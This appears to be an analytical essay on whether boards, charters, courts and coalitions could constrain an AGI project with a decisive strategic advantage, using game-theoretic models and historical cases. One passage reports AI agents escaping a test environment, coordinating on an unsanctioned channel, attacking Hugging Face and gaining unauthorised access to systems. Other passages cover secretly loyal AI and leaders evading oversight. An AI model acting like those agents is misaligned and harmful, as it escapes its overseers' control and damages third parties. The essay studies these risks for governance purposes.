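# Whether institutional checks on an AGI project survive decisive strategic advantage

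## The problem: a project stronger than those who constrain it

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many institutions to govern whichever organisation first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The proposals include independent boards, founding charters, supervision by courts and joint control by several governments. All are meant to restrain an organisation that may one day be stronger than the people restraining it. One question in AI governance is whether any of these institutions could still restrain it at that point. Political theorists have long asked the same question, usually about a king or an army.

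A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can already halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about this committee before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), disputes over the terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose rulings the State of California can enforce with its police and its power to seize property.

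The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring.

Now suppose the order comes just after the company has built a system that can break into any computer network, design new weapons and run factories without outside labour. The managers read the committee's order and carry on. The nonprofit votes to remove the directors who let them, but the directors refuse to leave. The Attorney General sues and wins, but nobody at the company obeys the judgment. The state sends officers to close the data centres, and the company keeps them out.

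Nobody in this story has changed a rule, so the committee, the nonprofit and the court keep all their *formal power* (what the rules allow them to decide), but they have lost their *actual power* (what they could bring about by force, money or organisation). Kolter's two delays are weak evidence about what would happen then, because when he asked for them OpenAI could not have defied a Californian court for long.

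### The terms

An *AGI project* is the company, government programme or coalition that builds AGI. Its *leader* is the person or small group that directs it. A *check* is any rule, body or person able to stop the project or its leader from doing something, or to make it costly. OpenAI's committee is a check, and so is a team of engineers who would walk out. A *charter* is the founding document that sets out a project's purposes, offices and limits. (OpenAI has published a statement of principles under the title "OpenAI Charter", but its certificate of incorporation comes closer to this sense.)

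The *capability gap* is the difference in power between the project and those who might constrain it. If the gap is partial, the project would probably win a contest with a court or a foreign government, but would suffer for it. If the gap is total, nobody can hurt the project enough to matter.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough to achieve "complete world domination". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, keeps Bostrom's wording in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) and gives a list, which it calls speculative, of what the holder might do: automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly,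 disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system.

A newer definition puts more weight on time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take it from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. It requires that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can sustain that position indefinitely. This matters for checks because if a project's rivals will catch up in two years, the people it overrides today may be able to punish it later. Patell and Guest make a related point about states, which may need reassurance only while they expect to be behind.

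### The argument that no check would bind

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) asks what, concretely, would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power.

1. A check binds a project only if someone can stop the project by force, or can impose a cost larger than what the project would gain by going ahead.
2. Whoever does this relies on something that the project needs or fears, such as money, electricity, computer chips, skilled labour, police or weapons.
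3. A project with a decisive strategic advantage can supply everything it needs for itself and defeat everything it might fear.
4. So nobody can stop such a project, or impose a large enough cost on it.
5. So no check binds the project unless the project wants it to.

Patell and Guest give a formal version of step 1's comparison of losses and gains. In their model, a state promises not to use a decisive advantage against a rival and faces a penalty *m* if it breaks the promise. An aggressive state, which values dominance at *V*, keeps the promise only if *V* ≤ *m*. The model concerns states, but the same inequality would apply to a company that weighs a fine against the profit from ignoring a regulator.

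A decisive advantage plausibly moves both quantities in the wrong direction. *V* rises because there is more to gain from dominance when it is within reach, and *m* falls because fewer people remain who could collect the penalty. A fine that would deter a company now might also not deter it later, since Patell and Guest observe that a sum that looks very large by today's standards could seem trivial after AI has brought about massive economic growth.

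The steps of the argument look valid, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to challenge its assumptions. All three are open to dispute: that the gap in power is total, that the project acts as one person, and that its aims are hostile to the check.

Whether a total gap is possible is contested. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI but not over competitors only slightly behind. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on even the most technologically powerful states. If the gap is only partial, step 3 fails for some of the items in step 2. A project that could defeat a police force might still depend on a foreign chip supplier, which would then have leverage over it that the police had lost.

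Historical conquests offer partial precedents for decisive strategic advantage, and people disagree about what they show. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book run by Katja Grace (2014), one participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples, since a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which the population had no immunity, and that many local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI could recruit human factions in the same way. He may well be right, but needing allies is a check on a conqueror, because they can desert him and have leverage over him until the conquest is complete.

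No project holds a decisive advantage in late 2026, though AI has advanced fast. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages on a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI has since designated its model Astra as having critical capabilities in cyber operations. This still falls well short of domination. Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI then took steps to slow its own training. OpenAI is also not the only company with such capabilities, since models made by Anthropic and Meta have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. And OpenAI was not directing the agents, which it took a week to recognise as its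 own, so their abilities added little to its power over a court.

The assumption of hostile aims requires only that the project would rather go ahead than obey a check, even if it has no wish to rule the world. For example, a project's leader might sincerely believe that a reckless competitor is a month behind. If the board then orders a halt, the leader may regard the order as a disastrous mistake and ignore it for the sake of the mission the board exists to protect.

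A project with overwhelming power might still keep a check because it agrees with it, or because the rule is *self-enforcing*, meaning that following it is in every party's interest even without an outside enforcer. Step 5 allows for both. Forethought suggests the first AGI project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but adds that this would be "the project's choice". Outsiders would then depend on the project's aims, which can change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. New people take office, and those already in office may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If a project welcomes its board today, that gives only limited assurance that it will still do so once it no longer needs the board.

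### The leader and the project

The most doubtful assumption is that the project acts as one person. A project's advantage over the rest of the world does not by itself give its leader power over the project.

Grace made an early version of this point in the reading group. A participant had suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace found it plausible that the country could have done this, but noted that any small group involved would have had a hard time dominating the world that way. The group would have needed aircrews, guards and supply officers to follow it against their own government, which most of them had no reason to do.

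The leader of an AGI project begins in much the same position. Engineers run the training, security staff control access to the systems, and technicians keep the data centres working. If they refuse an order, the leader may be unable to carry it out, however weak the rest of the world has become. Two capability gaps therefore matter, one between the project and outsiders and one between the leader and everyone else inside. Steps 1 to 5 concern the gap with outsiders, and they show that a leader is beyond all checks only if the gap inside the project is total as well.

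AI could close off that escape in a way the bomb could not, because an AI system can do the work of the people who might refuse. Much then depends on whose instructions the system follows. Forethought considers a company whose AGI answers to its chief executive, and thinks *de facto* autocracy would be likely. If the AGI answers instead to the company's proper governing bodies, the danger is smaller but remains, because the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or start ignoring them. Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, covertly training it to serve one person while it appears to serve the organisation. Forethought judged in a 2024 note that this would probably be easier to hide in a single centralised project, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

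The checks that remain therefore depend on whether a project gains a decisive advantage before or after its leader has AI systems that can replace its staff. If the leader still needs hundreds of people, they remain a check even after no outside body can act as one. If AI systems can already replace them, the leader personally controls the project's advantage over the world.

### Who stands outside the project

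Who could still constrain a project from outside depends on who is in it. Forethought compares projects led by a private company, by a single government, and by a consortium of governments.

A private company can be checked by its *host state*, the government of the territory where it operates. Forethought thinks a company is the least likely of these projects to become a *de facto* world government, because the state starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it by force or the threat of force. This seems right if the state notices the danger in time. But OpenAI took a week to connect its own models with the attack on Hugging Face, and an outside government will often know less than the company does. Taking over the company would not end the problem either, because the result would be a government project, which Forethought expects to be hastily arranged.

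When a single government leads the project, the host state is no longer outside the project. Courts, legislators and voters keep their formal power over the executive, but the police and the army, which would have to act against a company that defied the courts, now answer to the executive that runs the project. The outsiders with actual power are mostly foreign. Forethought suggests that other countries could obtain the model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) by threatening war or withholding components essential to making semiconductors. A single national project also removes domestic competitors, who have the expertise to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it. Forethought concedes that such a project could have checks and balances by design, but points out that these would be easier to reverse because they would depend on policy rather than competitive survival.

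A coalition shares formal control among *partners*, the governments or organisations that belong to it. It has the fewest outsiders able to resist it, because its members would have more military power together than any one of them has alone, might include the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries to make threats. But a member government that turned authoritarian would face opposition from the other members. Widening a project therefore shifts the responsibility for checking it from outsiders to members. Forethought weakly favours a coalition of democracies for these reasons, but only if the first AGI project may grow into a world government.

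Forethought also proposes that the partners commit to renegotiating the arrangement after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. This deadline is itself a check, so steps 1 to 5 apply to it too. If the coalition has a decisive advantage when the date arrives, no outsider can make it renegotiate, and the partners will do so only if some of them insist on it and have the actual power to make the others comply.

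## How a limit on a ruler can hold without an enforcer

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no law can bind a sovereign, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. His promise to obey the law is therefore a promise only to himself. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) quotes Hobbes's conclusion: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Hobbes thought that appointing a judge over the sovereign would not help, because a judge who could punish him would be the real sovereign, and somebody would then have to restrain the judge.

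The checks on an AGI project face the same difficulty. OpenAI's safety committee ultimately relies on a court and its police, but this does not explain why the police obey the court. Levinson thinks constitutional lawyers stop too early when they name courts as the enforcers of a constitution, because they still have to explain why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels", a phrase he borrows from Matthew Stephenson.

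People with guns often submit to limits on their power, and political economists have an explanation that does not need a final enforcer. They argue that a limit holds because it is an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently as long as everyone else behaves the same. The ruler respects the limit because he expects his subjects to resist together if he crosses it, and each subject would resist because she expects the others to.

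Two merchants can keep each other honest by threatening to stop trading, but *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) points out that most citizens cannot credibly threaten to leave their ruler. They usually have to threaten rebellion instead. A ruler is typically stronger than any one group of citizens but may be weaker than all of them combined, so the strength of the threat depends on whether the groups would act together.

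### Weingast's game

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this idea as a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens, A and B. Each round has three steps.

1. The sovereign either keeps the limits on his power or takes wealth from one or both groups. If he takes from only one, he can give part of the proceeds to the other.
2. Each group decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing what the other will do. A challenge is costly even if it succeeds.
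3. If both groups challenge the sovereign, he fails. If only one does, or neither, he succeeds.

The illustrative table below takes some of its numbers from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), a laboratory study of the game. In that version, a group loses 6 when the sovereign takes from it, but he gains only 3 because the seizure destroys half the wealth. He can pass 1 of those 3 to the other group. The table also assumes that each challenger loses 1 by challenging and that a defeated sovereign loses 6. All figures are gains or losses compared with a round in which he respects the limits.

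| What happens | Sovereign | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps the limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He takes from both, and neither challenges | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He takes from both, and only A challenges | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| He takes from both, and both challenge | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| He takes from A and pays B, and neither challenges | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He takes from A and pays B, and only A challenges | +2 | −7 | +1 |
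| He takes from A and pays B, and only B challenges | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| He takes from A and pays B, and both challenge | −6 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the players meet only once, and the sovereign takes from A and pays B. B gets +1 by acquiescing, whatever A does. It would get −1 by joining a challenge from A and 0 by challenging alone, so it acquiesces. A can predict this and acquiesces too, because it would rather lose 6 than lose 7 in a hopeless challenge. Breaking the limits leaves the sovereign 2 better off than keeping them, so he breaks them. He may do better still by taking from both groups, if each expects the other to acquiesce.

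The result can change if the game repeats indefinitely. Weingast showed that if the players are patient enough, the following strategies form an equilibrium. Each group challenges every transgression, including one that benefits it, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever acquiesces, both stop resisting for good. The sovereign respects the limits until a group acquiesces, then takes from both groups in every later round.

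Now let the sovereign offer B a share of what he takes from A. If B refuses and joins A's challenge, B loses 1 in this round and nothing afterwards. If B accepts, it gains 1 in this round, but A will never again come to its aid and B loses 6 in every round that follows. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that B gives to the next round compared with the present one. (It is low if B is impatient or expects the game to end soon.) B does at least as well by challenging if

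−1 ≥ 1 − 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is at least 1/4. This is the threshold that Cason and Mui report for their version. Above it the sovereign can expect a joint challenge, which would cost him 6, so he leaves both groups alone. B does not need to care about A at all. It defends A because it would be the next victim once their alliance had collapsed.

The repeated game also has bad equilibria. In one, the sovereign takes from A and pays B in every round, and neither group resists because each correctly expects the other to do nothing. Patience makes it possible for limits to hold but does not ensure that they will, because the outcome depends on what the groups expect of each other.

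The players can be people other than a king and his subjects. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, for example, Myerson (2008) considers an autocrat whose own supporters need to trust him. In an AGI project, the sovereign might be a chief executive who wants to abolish the safety committee and offers investors a larger share of the profits if they let him. The investors are then in B's position, and they have a selfish reason to defend the committee if they think the chief executive would attack their rights next.

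### What a written constitution adds

Suppose the king imposes a new charge on shipping. The merchants think it is theft, but the landowners think it is an ordinary way to pay for the navy. The landowners would resist anything they recognised as theft, but they don't resist this charge. The merchants know that opinion is divided, so they may not resist either.

A written rule can solve this problem. If the constitution forbids any tax without the consent of Parliament, both groups can see whether Parliament has consented, and each knows that the other can see it. The rule gives them a *focal point*, an obvious option that people coordinate on because each expects the others to choose it. Mittal and Weingast's consensus condition, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, is that a constitution must create focal points that help citizens act together against officials who break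 it. They add that citizens are unlikely to defend a rule unless most of them think it benefits them.

In earlier work on this approach, Russell Hardin (1989) and Peter Ordeshook (1992) argued that a constitution is better understood as a coordination device than as a contract. A contract usually needs a court to enforce it. A convention such as driving on the right needs much less enforcement, because nobody wants to be the only person driving on the left. The comparison is helpful but understates the problem, because a driver gains nothing by switching sides, whereas group B gains by taking the sovereign's bribe. Weingast therefore describes policing a ruler as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve on their own.

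If this account is right, the wording of a project's charter matters even when no court can enforce it. A clause requiring the company to benefit humanity would give staff and investors little to coordinate on, since they could argue for months about whether a decision had broken it. If the charter instead forbade releasing any model without the committee's published approval, they would all know of a breach on the same day.

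### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had students play a version of this game for money, in groups of three. When they reshuffled the groups every round and allowed no messages, leaders transgressed 92.5% of the time in the later rounds. When the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, the figure fell to 67.4%. It fell below 45% when the two responders could also send each other private, non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist before deciding. In an earlier one-round version, Cason and Mui found that communication raised the share of rounds without any transgression from 7% to between 25% and 37%, even though purely selfish players in a single round should have ignored non-binding messages.

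Repetition helped less than one might have hoped, and Cason and Mui have a convincing explanation. Weingast had considered how the groups might use the past to decide whether to trust each other, but a leader can use it too. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader went on to transgress at least six times, the leader began by dividing the responders and only the favoured one resisted. In eight of those nine, the leader made that person the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance to divide-and-conquer rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

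The experiments used students playing for a few dollars, so they are weak evidence of how courtiers or engineers would behave, although Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, found much the same rates of transgression and resistance when groups rather than individuals made each decision. Still, the experiments suggest that me-too resistance is fragile, because it depends on people being able to talk without the leader listening and to resist without the leader singling them out. The leader of an AGI project could remove both protections by having AI systems read every internal message.

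### England after 1688

Weingast applied his model to the Glorious Revolution. Charles II had moved against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. His brother James II then alienated the Tories too. Politicians from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 set out what a monarch must not do, including raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

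This looks much like the game. Charles had divided his opponents, but James united them, and they then wrote down the limits they would defend together. But the English parties did not depose James by coordination alone, because William brought an army. The episode is therefore better evidence for how the limits lasted than for how they began.

North and Weingast argued in 1989 that the effect of the 1688 settlement was visible in the market for government debt. Law (2005) summarises their case in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*. English kings had repudiated debts and once seized bullion that merchants stored in the Tower of London for safety, so lenders charged kings higher interest than the kings' wealthy subjects paid. After 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and it represented commercial interests that would not tolerate repudiation or seizure. The Crown could also no longer dismiss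 judges who displeased it. Government borrowing then grew greatly while interest rates fell sharply, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders now believed the Crown's promises.

In a passage that PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* reproduces, they also write that rulers have very seldom earned this trust through good behaviour alone, because the need for money eventually drove them to break their agreements.

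Other economic historians have disputed the evidence on interest rates. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the rates on British government debt remained high and volatile for decades after the revolution, and that wars were a major reason. Gregory Clark (1996) looked at the returns on private assets such as land and found no sign that 1688 had made property more secure. He thought property had been secure long before then.

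These findings weaken North and Weingast's account of English finance more than they weaken the theory of self-enforcing limits. Rates might have fallen slowly because lenders needed decades to learn that Parliament would defend the settlement. But better tax collection and more developed financial markets would also have lowered rates slowly, so we can't tell from interest rates which explanation is right. I would put more weight on the fact that no British monarch since 1689 has managed to tax without Parliament.

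Even if the settlement did bind the Crown, Law argues that it only moved the original problem to Parliament. Parliament can make or repeal any law, so it now has the unlimited legal power that the king once had. If anything prevents it from confiscating its creditors' property, it must again be the people who would resist, some of whom sit in Parliament.

### Magna Carta

In 1215 rebellious barons seized London and forced King John to accept Magna Carta. The charter gave a court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons themselves, the power to seize the king's property if he broke his word. Within three months the two sides were at war again. The version that John's son Henry III issued in 1225 had no such court or other enforcer, but later kings confirmed it, and Leeson and Suarez regard it as an effective limit on royal power.

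Leeson and Suarez explain the difference with three conditions drawn from Weingast and others. A self-enforcing constitution must set clear and public limits, leave both the ruler and the citizens who negotiate it better off, and serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

The charter of 1215 met the last condition, since it offered something to barons, clergy, knights and towns. But it required John to return property he had taken "unjustly" without defining the word, and copies reached only a handful of communities. It also left John worse off, because the barons' court would have left him with little more than the title of king, so he preferred to risk another rebellion. The later versions dropped the court and the clauses on past seizures, and a separate Charter of the Forest clarified the disputed forest laws. By 1225 Henry also had a reason to agree, because he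 needed money to defend his lands in France and the barons would pay if he reissued the charter.

This reading is plausible, but a lot had changed between 1215 and 1225. John was dead, the rebels had nearly lost the war, and a council had ruled England for years on behalf of the young Henry III. Many historians think the charter lasted because of this experience of government by council. Leeson and Suarez reply that if the nobles' power during the regency had been decisive, the new versions should have favoured the nobles more, but they removed the clauses that had favoured them most. This counts somewhat against the historians' explanation, but it does not rule out that the nobles had become used to being consulted. Henry's barons also went to war with him in the 1260s, so the threat of rebellion did not always deter him.

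A less famous charter supports the condition about whom a constitution must serve. In 1201 King John confirmed the right of England's Jews to live and move freely in the kingdom, but Edward I expelled them in 1290. According to Leeson and Suarez, barons had asked for the expulsion in exchange for consenting to a new tax. The king respected the barons' own charter, and they used the bargaining power it gave them to help him break the Jews' charter.

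### When the balance of power shifts

Most constitutions do not last. Mittal and Weingast cite an estimate that the median democracy survives only sixteen years. They think a stable constitution needs two things besides consensus. The first is the *limit condition*, which requires it to protect whatever matters most to the groups that could overthrow it, so that they have less to fear from losing an election and less reason to support a coup. The second is adaptive efficiency, the ability to adapt its rules when circumstances change.

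Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) say in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that all successful constitutions satisfy the limit condition. It is hard to see what evidence could refute this, because when a constitution fails, one can nearly always find a powerful group that felt threatened. The idea is more informative when someone can identify the rule that protected a group and show what happened after it lapsed.

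Weingast finds such a case in the American Civil War. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that constitutional democracy in the United States had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The Constitution protected slaveholders in several ways, but in *American Civil War Project* Weingast thinks these protections would not have been enough against a determined majority. An informal practice reassured the South instead. By 1796 there were eight free states and eight slave states, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850, so each section had half the Senate and could veto national laws.

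In the 1850s the practice broke down. Immigration had made the North much larger, and slavery was no longer economically viable in the western territories that might have become new slave states. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not bind the next president, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

On this account, the balance in the Senate protected slaveholders because they could break up the Union. It did not protect the people they enslaved, who had far more at stake but could not threaten the government. A self-enforcing limit protects a group only while that group can threaten the ruler.

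Weingast assumes in his game that A and B can defeat the sovereign if they act together. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, finds that no constitution can be self-enforcing if one party has too great an advantage in a fight.

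## What a capability gap does to self-enforcement

Grossman's finding leaves open how great an advantage is too great. In Weingast's game, two groups that challenge the ruler together always defeat him, and a capability gap makes that unrealistic. Let *s* be the probability that a joint challenge succeeds. If the ruler breaks a limit, he gains *G* when the challenge fails and loses *L* when it succeeds, so on average he gains (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*. A ruler who expects a challenge and cares only about this average breaks the limit when

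*s* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10%. Opponents who would lose 85% of the time could still deter him, because he would lose nine times as much in a defeat as he would gain from a victory. A check can therefore survive a large capability gap if opponents still have a high enough chance of winning.

If the chance *s* is zero, the ruler never suffers *L*, so raising *L* has no effect. If *s* is slightly above zero, a large enough loss would work in principle, but *L* has to be at least 99 times *G* when *s* is 1%, and 999 times when it is 0.1%. *L* is also limited, because a court can take no more than a chief executive's fortune, freedom or life.

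The gap also changes the gain. Suppose dominance comes within reach and *G* rises from 10 to 90 while *L* stays the same. The threshold then rises from 10% to 50%. Opponents with a 20% chance used to deter the ruler but no longer do, even though they are as strong as before.

The opponents also need a reason to act. Suppose, as in the table for Weingast's game, that each group loses 6 when the ruler robs it and 1 when it challenges him. In a single round, joining a challenge is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-six chance of success, or about 17%. If the real chance is 12%, a ruler with a 10% threshold would fear a challenge but have no reason to expect one. People who care about later rounds may accept worse odds. Still, a capability gap can remove a check by discouraging the people who would enforce it, even when a challenge would be a serious risk to the ruler.

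### Why an autocrat gains from a court that can punish him

So far *s* has been a fixed number, but much of a ruler's strength consists of people who fight for him, and he has to persuade them to do it. Myerson builds his model around this problem. An autocrat rules an island that yields an income *R* each year. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and he has to defeat each one in battle to stay in power. He has *n* captains, each of whom bears a cost *c* in every battle, and together they win with probability *p*. Everyone discounts future income at a rate *δ*. (A low *δ* here means patience, whereas in Weingast's game a high *δ* did.)

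The ruler pays his captains after they fight. Once a battle is over, he does not need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the money. If he could cheat them without consequences, they would expect him to and would not fight for him, which makes it hard for someone who would be completely unconstrained as ruler to take power in the first place.

In Myerson's account, an *absolute* ruler deals with each captain separately, so a captain he cheats will desert him, but the others never hear of it. In a *weak court*, the captains talk to each other, and if the ruler cheats one of them, none will fight for him when the next challenger comes. In a *strong court*, the captains' loss of confidence produces a challenger at once, and the ruler falls.

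In Myerson's numerical example, an absolute ruler cannot raise any force against rivals with more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 for a ruler with a weak court and about 38 for one with a strong court. When rulers with strong courts compete, each recruits 30 captains and promises them 83% of the island's revenue. A would-be absolute ruler has no chance in that contest because he cannot raise a force against a rival with 30 captains.

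In the same example, the ruler has a strong incentive to cheat. After a victory, his future income is worth 100 to him if he goes on paying his 30 captains, and 360 if he stops and keeps everything until the next challenger removes him. He pays only because a strong court would remove him sooner if he stopped.

The founder of an AGI project who still needs to attract engineers and investors may have a selfish reason to want a board that can dismiss him, because such a board makes his promises to them more believable. That reason weakens once he has what he needed from them.

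### When challengers become rare

Myerson's weak court shows what then happens to the captains' hold on the ruler.

1. A captain will fight only if his pay *y* is at least *c*(*δ* + *λ*)/*p*. Otherwise the expected reward does not cover the cost of the battle.
2. If the ruler pays all *n* captains, his position is worth (*R* − *ny*)/(*δ* + *λ* − *λp*) to him.
3. If he cheats, he keeps all the revenue until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. This is worth *R*/(*δ* + *λ*).
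4. He keeps paying as long as the value in step 2 is at least the value in step 3, which means that his total wage bill *ny* can be at most *λpR*/(*δ* + *λ*).

Putting the lowest wage from step 1 into step 4 gives the largest number of captains he can credibly promise to pay:

*n* ≤ *λp*²*R* / [*c*(*δ* + *λ*)²].

The table works this out for *R* = 100, *c* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.05.

| Average time between challengers | *λ* | Most the ruler will pay, as a share of revenue | Most captains |
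|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.05 | 25% | 125 |
| 100 years | 0.01 | 8.3% | 69 |
| 1,000 years | 0.001 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

The ruler in the last row is no better at fighting than the ruler in the first, since each wins half his battles. He just hardly ever has to fight, and a weak court can threaten him only with the loss of help in battle. (Twenty years is the best interval for the captains with these numbers. If challengers come more often than that, the limit falls again, because captains who fight often need higher pay.)

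A decisive strategic advantage would plausibly lower *λ* a great deal, since its holder could stop others from building a comparable system. If the project's staff could do nothing but leave, they would be in the same position as the captains in the last row.

A strong court holds up much better because its members can depose the ruler themselves, without waiting for an invader. If *λ* falls almost to zero in Myerson's example and nothing else changes, the number of captains that competing rulers recruit rises from 30 to nearly 135. The absence of outside rivals does not by itself free a leader from the people around him. In an AGI project, a safety team whose members can only resign resembles a weak court, while directors who can cut off the chief executive's access to the AI system and give it to someone else are closer to a strong one.

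Myerson thinks rulers such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin could terrorise their own courtiers because a tyrant can spread enough suspicion to stop his captains from coordinating. He thinks such regimes are exceptional, because nobody would have helped the tyrant to power if they had foreseen how he would rule. He also thinks they are weak competitors, since every regime eventually faces an outside challenge and then needs captains who serve willingly. This is reassuring about most states in history, but much less so about a project with a decisive advantage, which might never face such a challenge.

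### When machines replace the captains

Step 3 assumes that a ruler without captains is certain to lose his next battle. If he could replace them, they would have less power over him. Myerson observes that a ruler who could replace his captains at no cost would have no incentive to pay any of them, and that courtiers therefore need to supervise whom he recruits. In an AGI project, recruitment would include replacing staff with AI systems.

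Myerson does not work out what happens when replacement is possible but imperfect. The following extension is not in his paper, though it needs only a small change to his model. Suppose the ruler has machines that obey him and that win a battle with probability *q* after every captain has left. If he cheats the captains he may now survive several challenges, so the value of cheating in step 3 rises to *R*/(*δ* + *λ* − *λq*). The limit becomes

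*n* ≤ *λp*(*p* − *q*)*R* / [*c*(*δ* + *λ*)(*δ* + *λ* − *λq*)].

In the first row of the table, a challenger comes every 20 years and the captains win half their battles. The limit is 125 captains, as before, if the machines are useless (*q* = 0). It falls to 31 if the machines alone would win 40% of battles, and to zero if they would win 50%.

In that last case the ruler is far from dominant, because rivals attack as often as ever and beat him half the time. But his captains cannot constrain him, since he does just as well without them. A project's leader can therefore escape its internal check well before the project has a decisive advantage over outsiders.

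The important quantity is *p* − *q*, how much people add to the chance of winning, and AI does not have to shrink it. If AI tools raised the captains' chance to 90% while machines alone had a 50% chance, the limit would be 240, nearly twice what it was without AI. A project could therefore become much more powerful and, for a while, more dependent on its staff. This cannot continue forever, because neither probability can exceed 1. If the project would win every battle with its people and 99% of battles without them, the limit would fall to about 10.

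The extension assumes a weak court, and machines might not defeat a strong one. If the captains hold the keys to the armoury, they can disarm the ruler before he dismisses them. The calculation also counts only machines that obey the ruler personally. If the machines obey the captains collectively, or refuse to take part in a dispute between the ruler and the captains, *q* is low however well they fight.

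### Formal power and actual power

Myerson's captains have no legal rights on the island, and the ruler pays them only because of what they could do to him. Real projects have charters that give people rights, and reformers often hope to restrain a project by giving its board or regulators more rights. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) gives a reason to doubt that more rights will be enough.

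They call formal power *de jure* and actual power *de facto*. In their model, a reform that shifts formal power to one group gives the other a reason to invest more in actual power. An elite that loses control of the legislature, for example, has more reason to bribe legislators or hire thugs. This investment may partly or completely offset the reform, so a country can change its constitution and end up with much the same policies.

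Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for a democracy that survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite. One of their examples is the American South. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments freed the slaves and gave Black men the vote, but the planters kept most of the land, and armed groups such as the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black voters from the polls. Southern agriculture continued to rely on cheap labour from people with few practical alternatives.

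Something similar could happen in an AGI project. Suppose a new charter gives the safety committee a veto over every large training run. The chief executive then has more reason to move the best engineers into a subsidiary the committee does not oversee, or to win over the officials who would have to enforce the veto. A capability gap would make such efforts easier, because AI systems could do much of the lobbying, and eventually the guarding and fighting as well.

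The elite's actual power does not have to offset a loss of formal power completely. When Acemoglu and Robinson limit how far the elite can use its actual power in a democracy, or make economic institutions hard to change, a society's present institutions affect which ones it is likely to have later, so winning formal power makes a lasting difference. For a project, this suggests that a veto is worth more if the charter also restricts how the chief executive can get round it, for instance by requiring the committee's consent before any engineers or computer chips leave the company.

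Formal power can also become actual power. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state. A senior post brings an official money, prestige and followers. In Meng's account, such officials gradually become able to challenge the autocrat, and their threat of rebellion makes him keep sharing power. A board member who controls the computing budget might gain this kind of power, but one who only attends meetings and votes probably would not.

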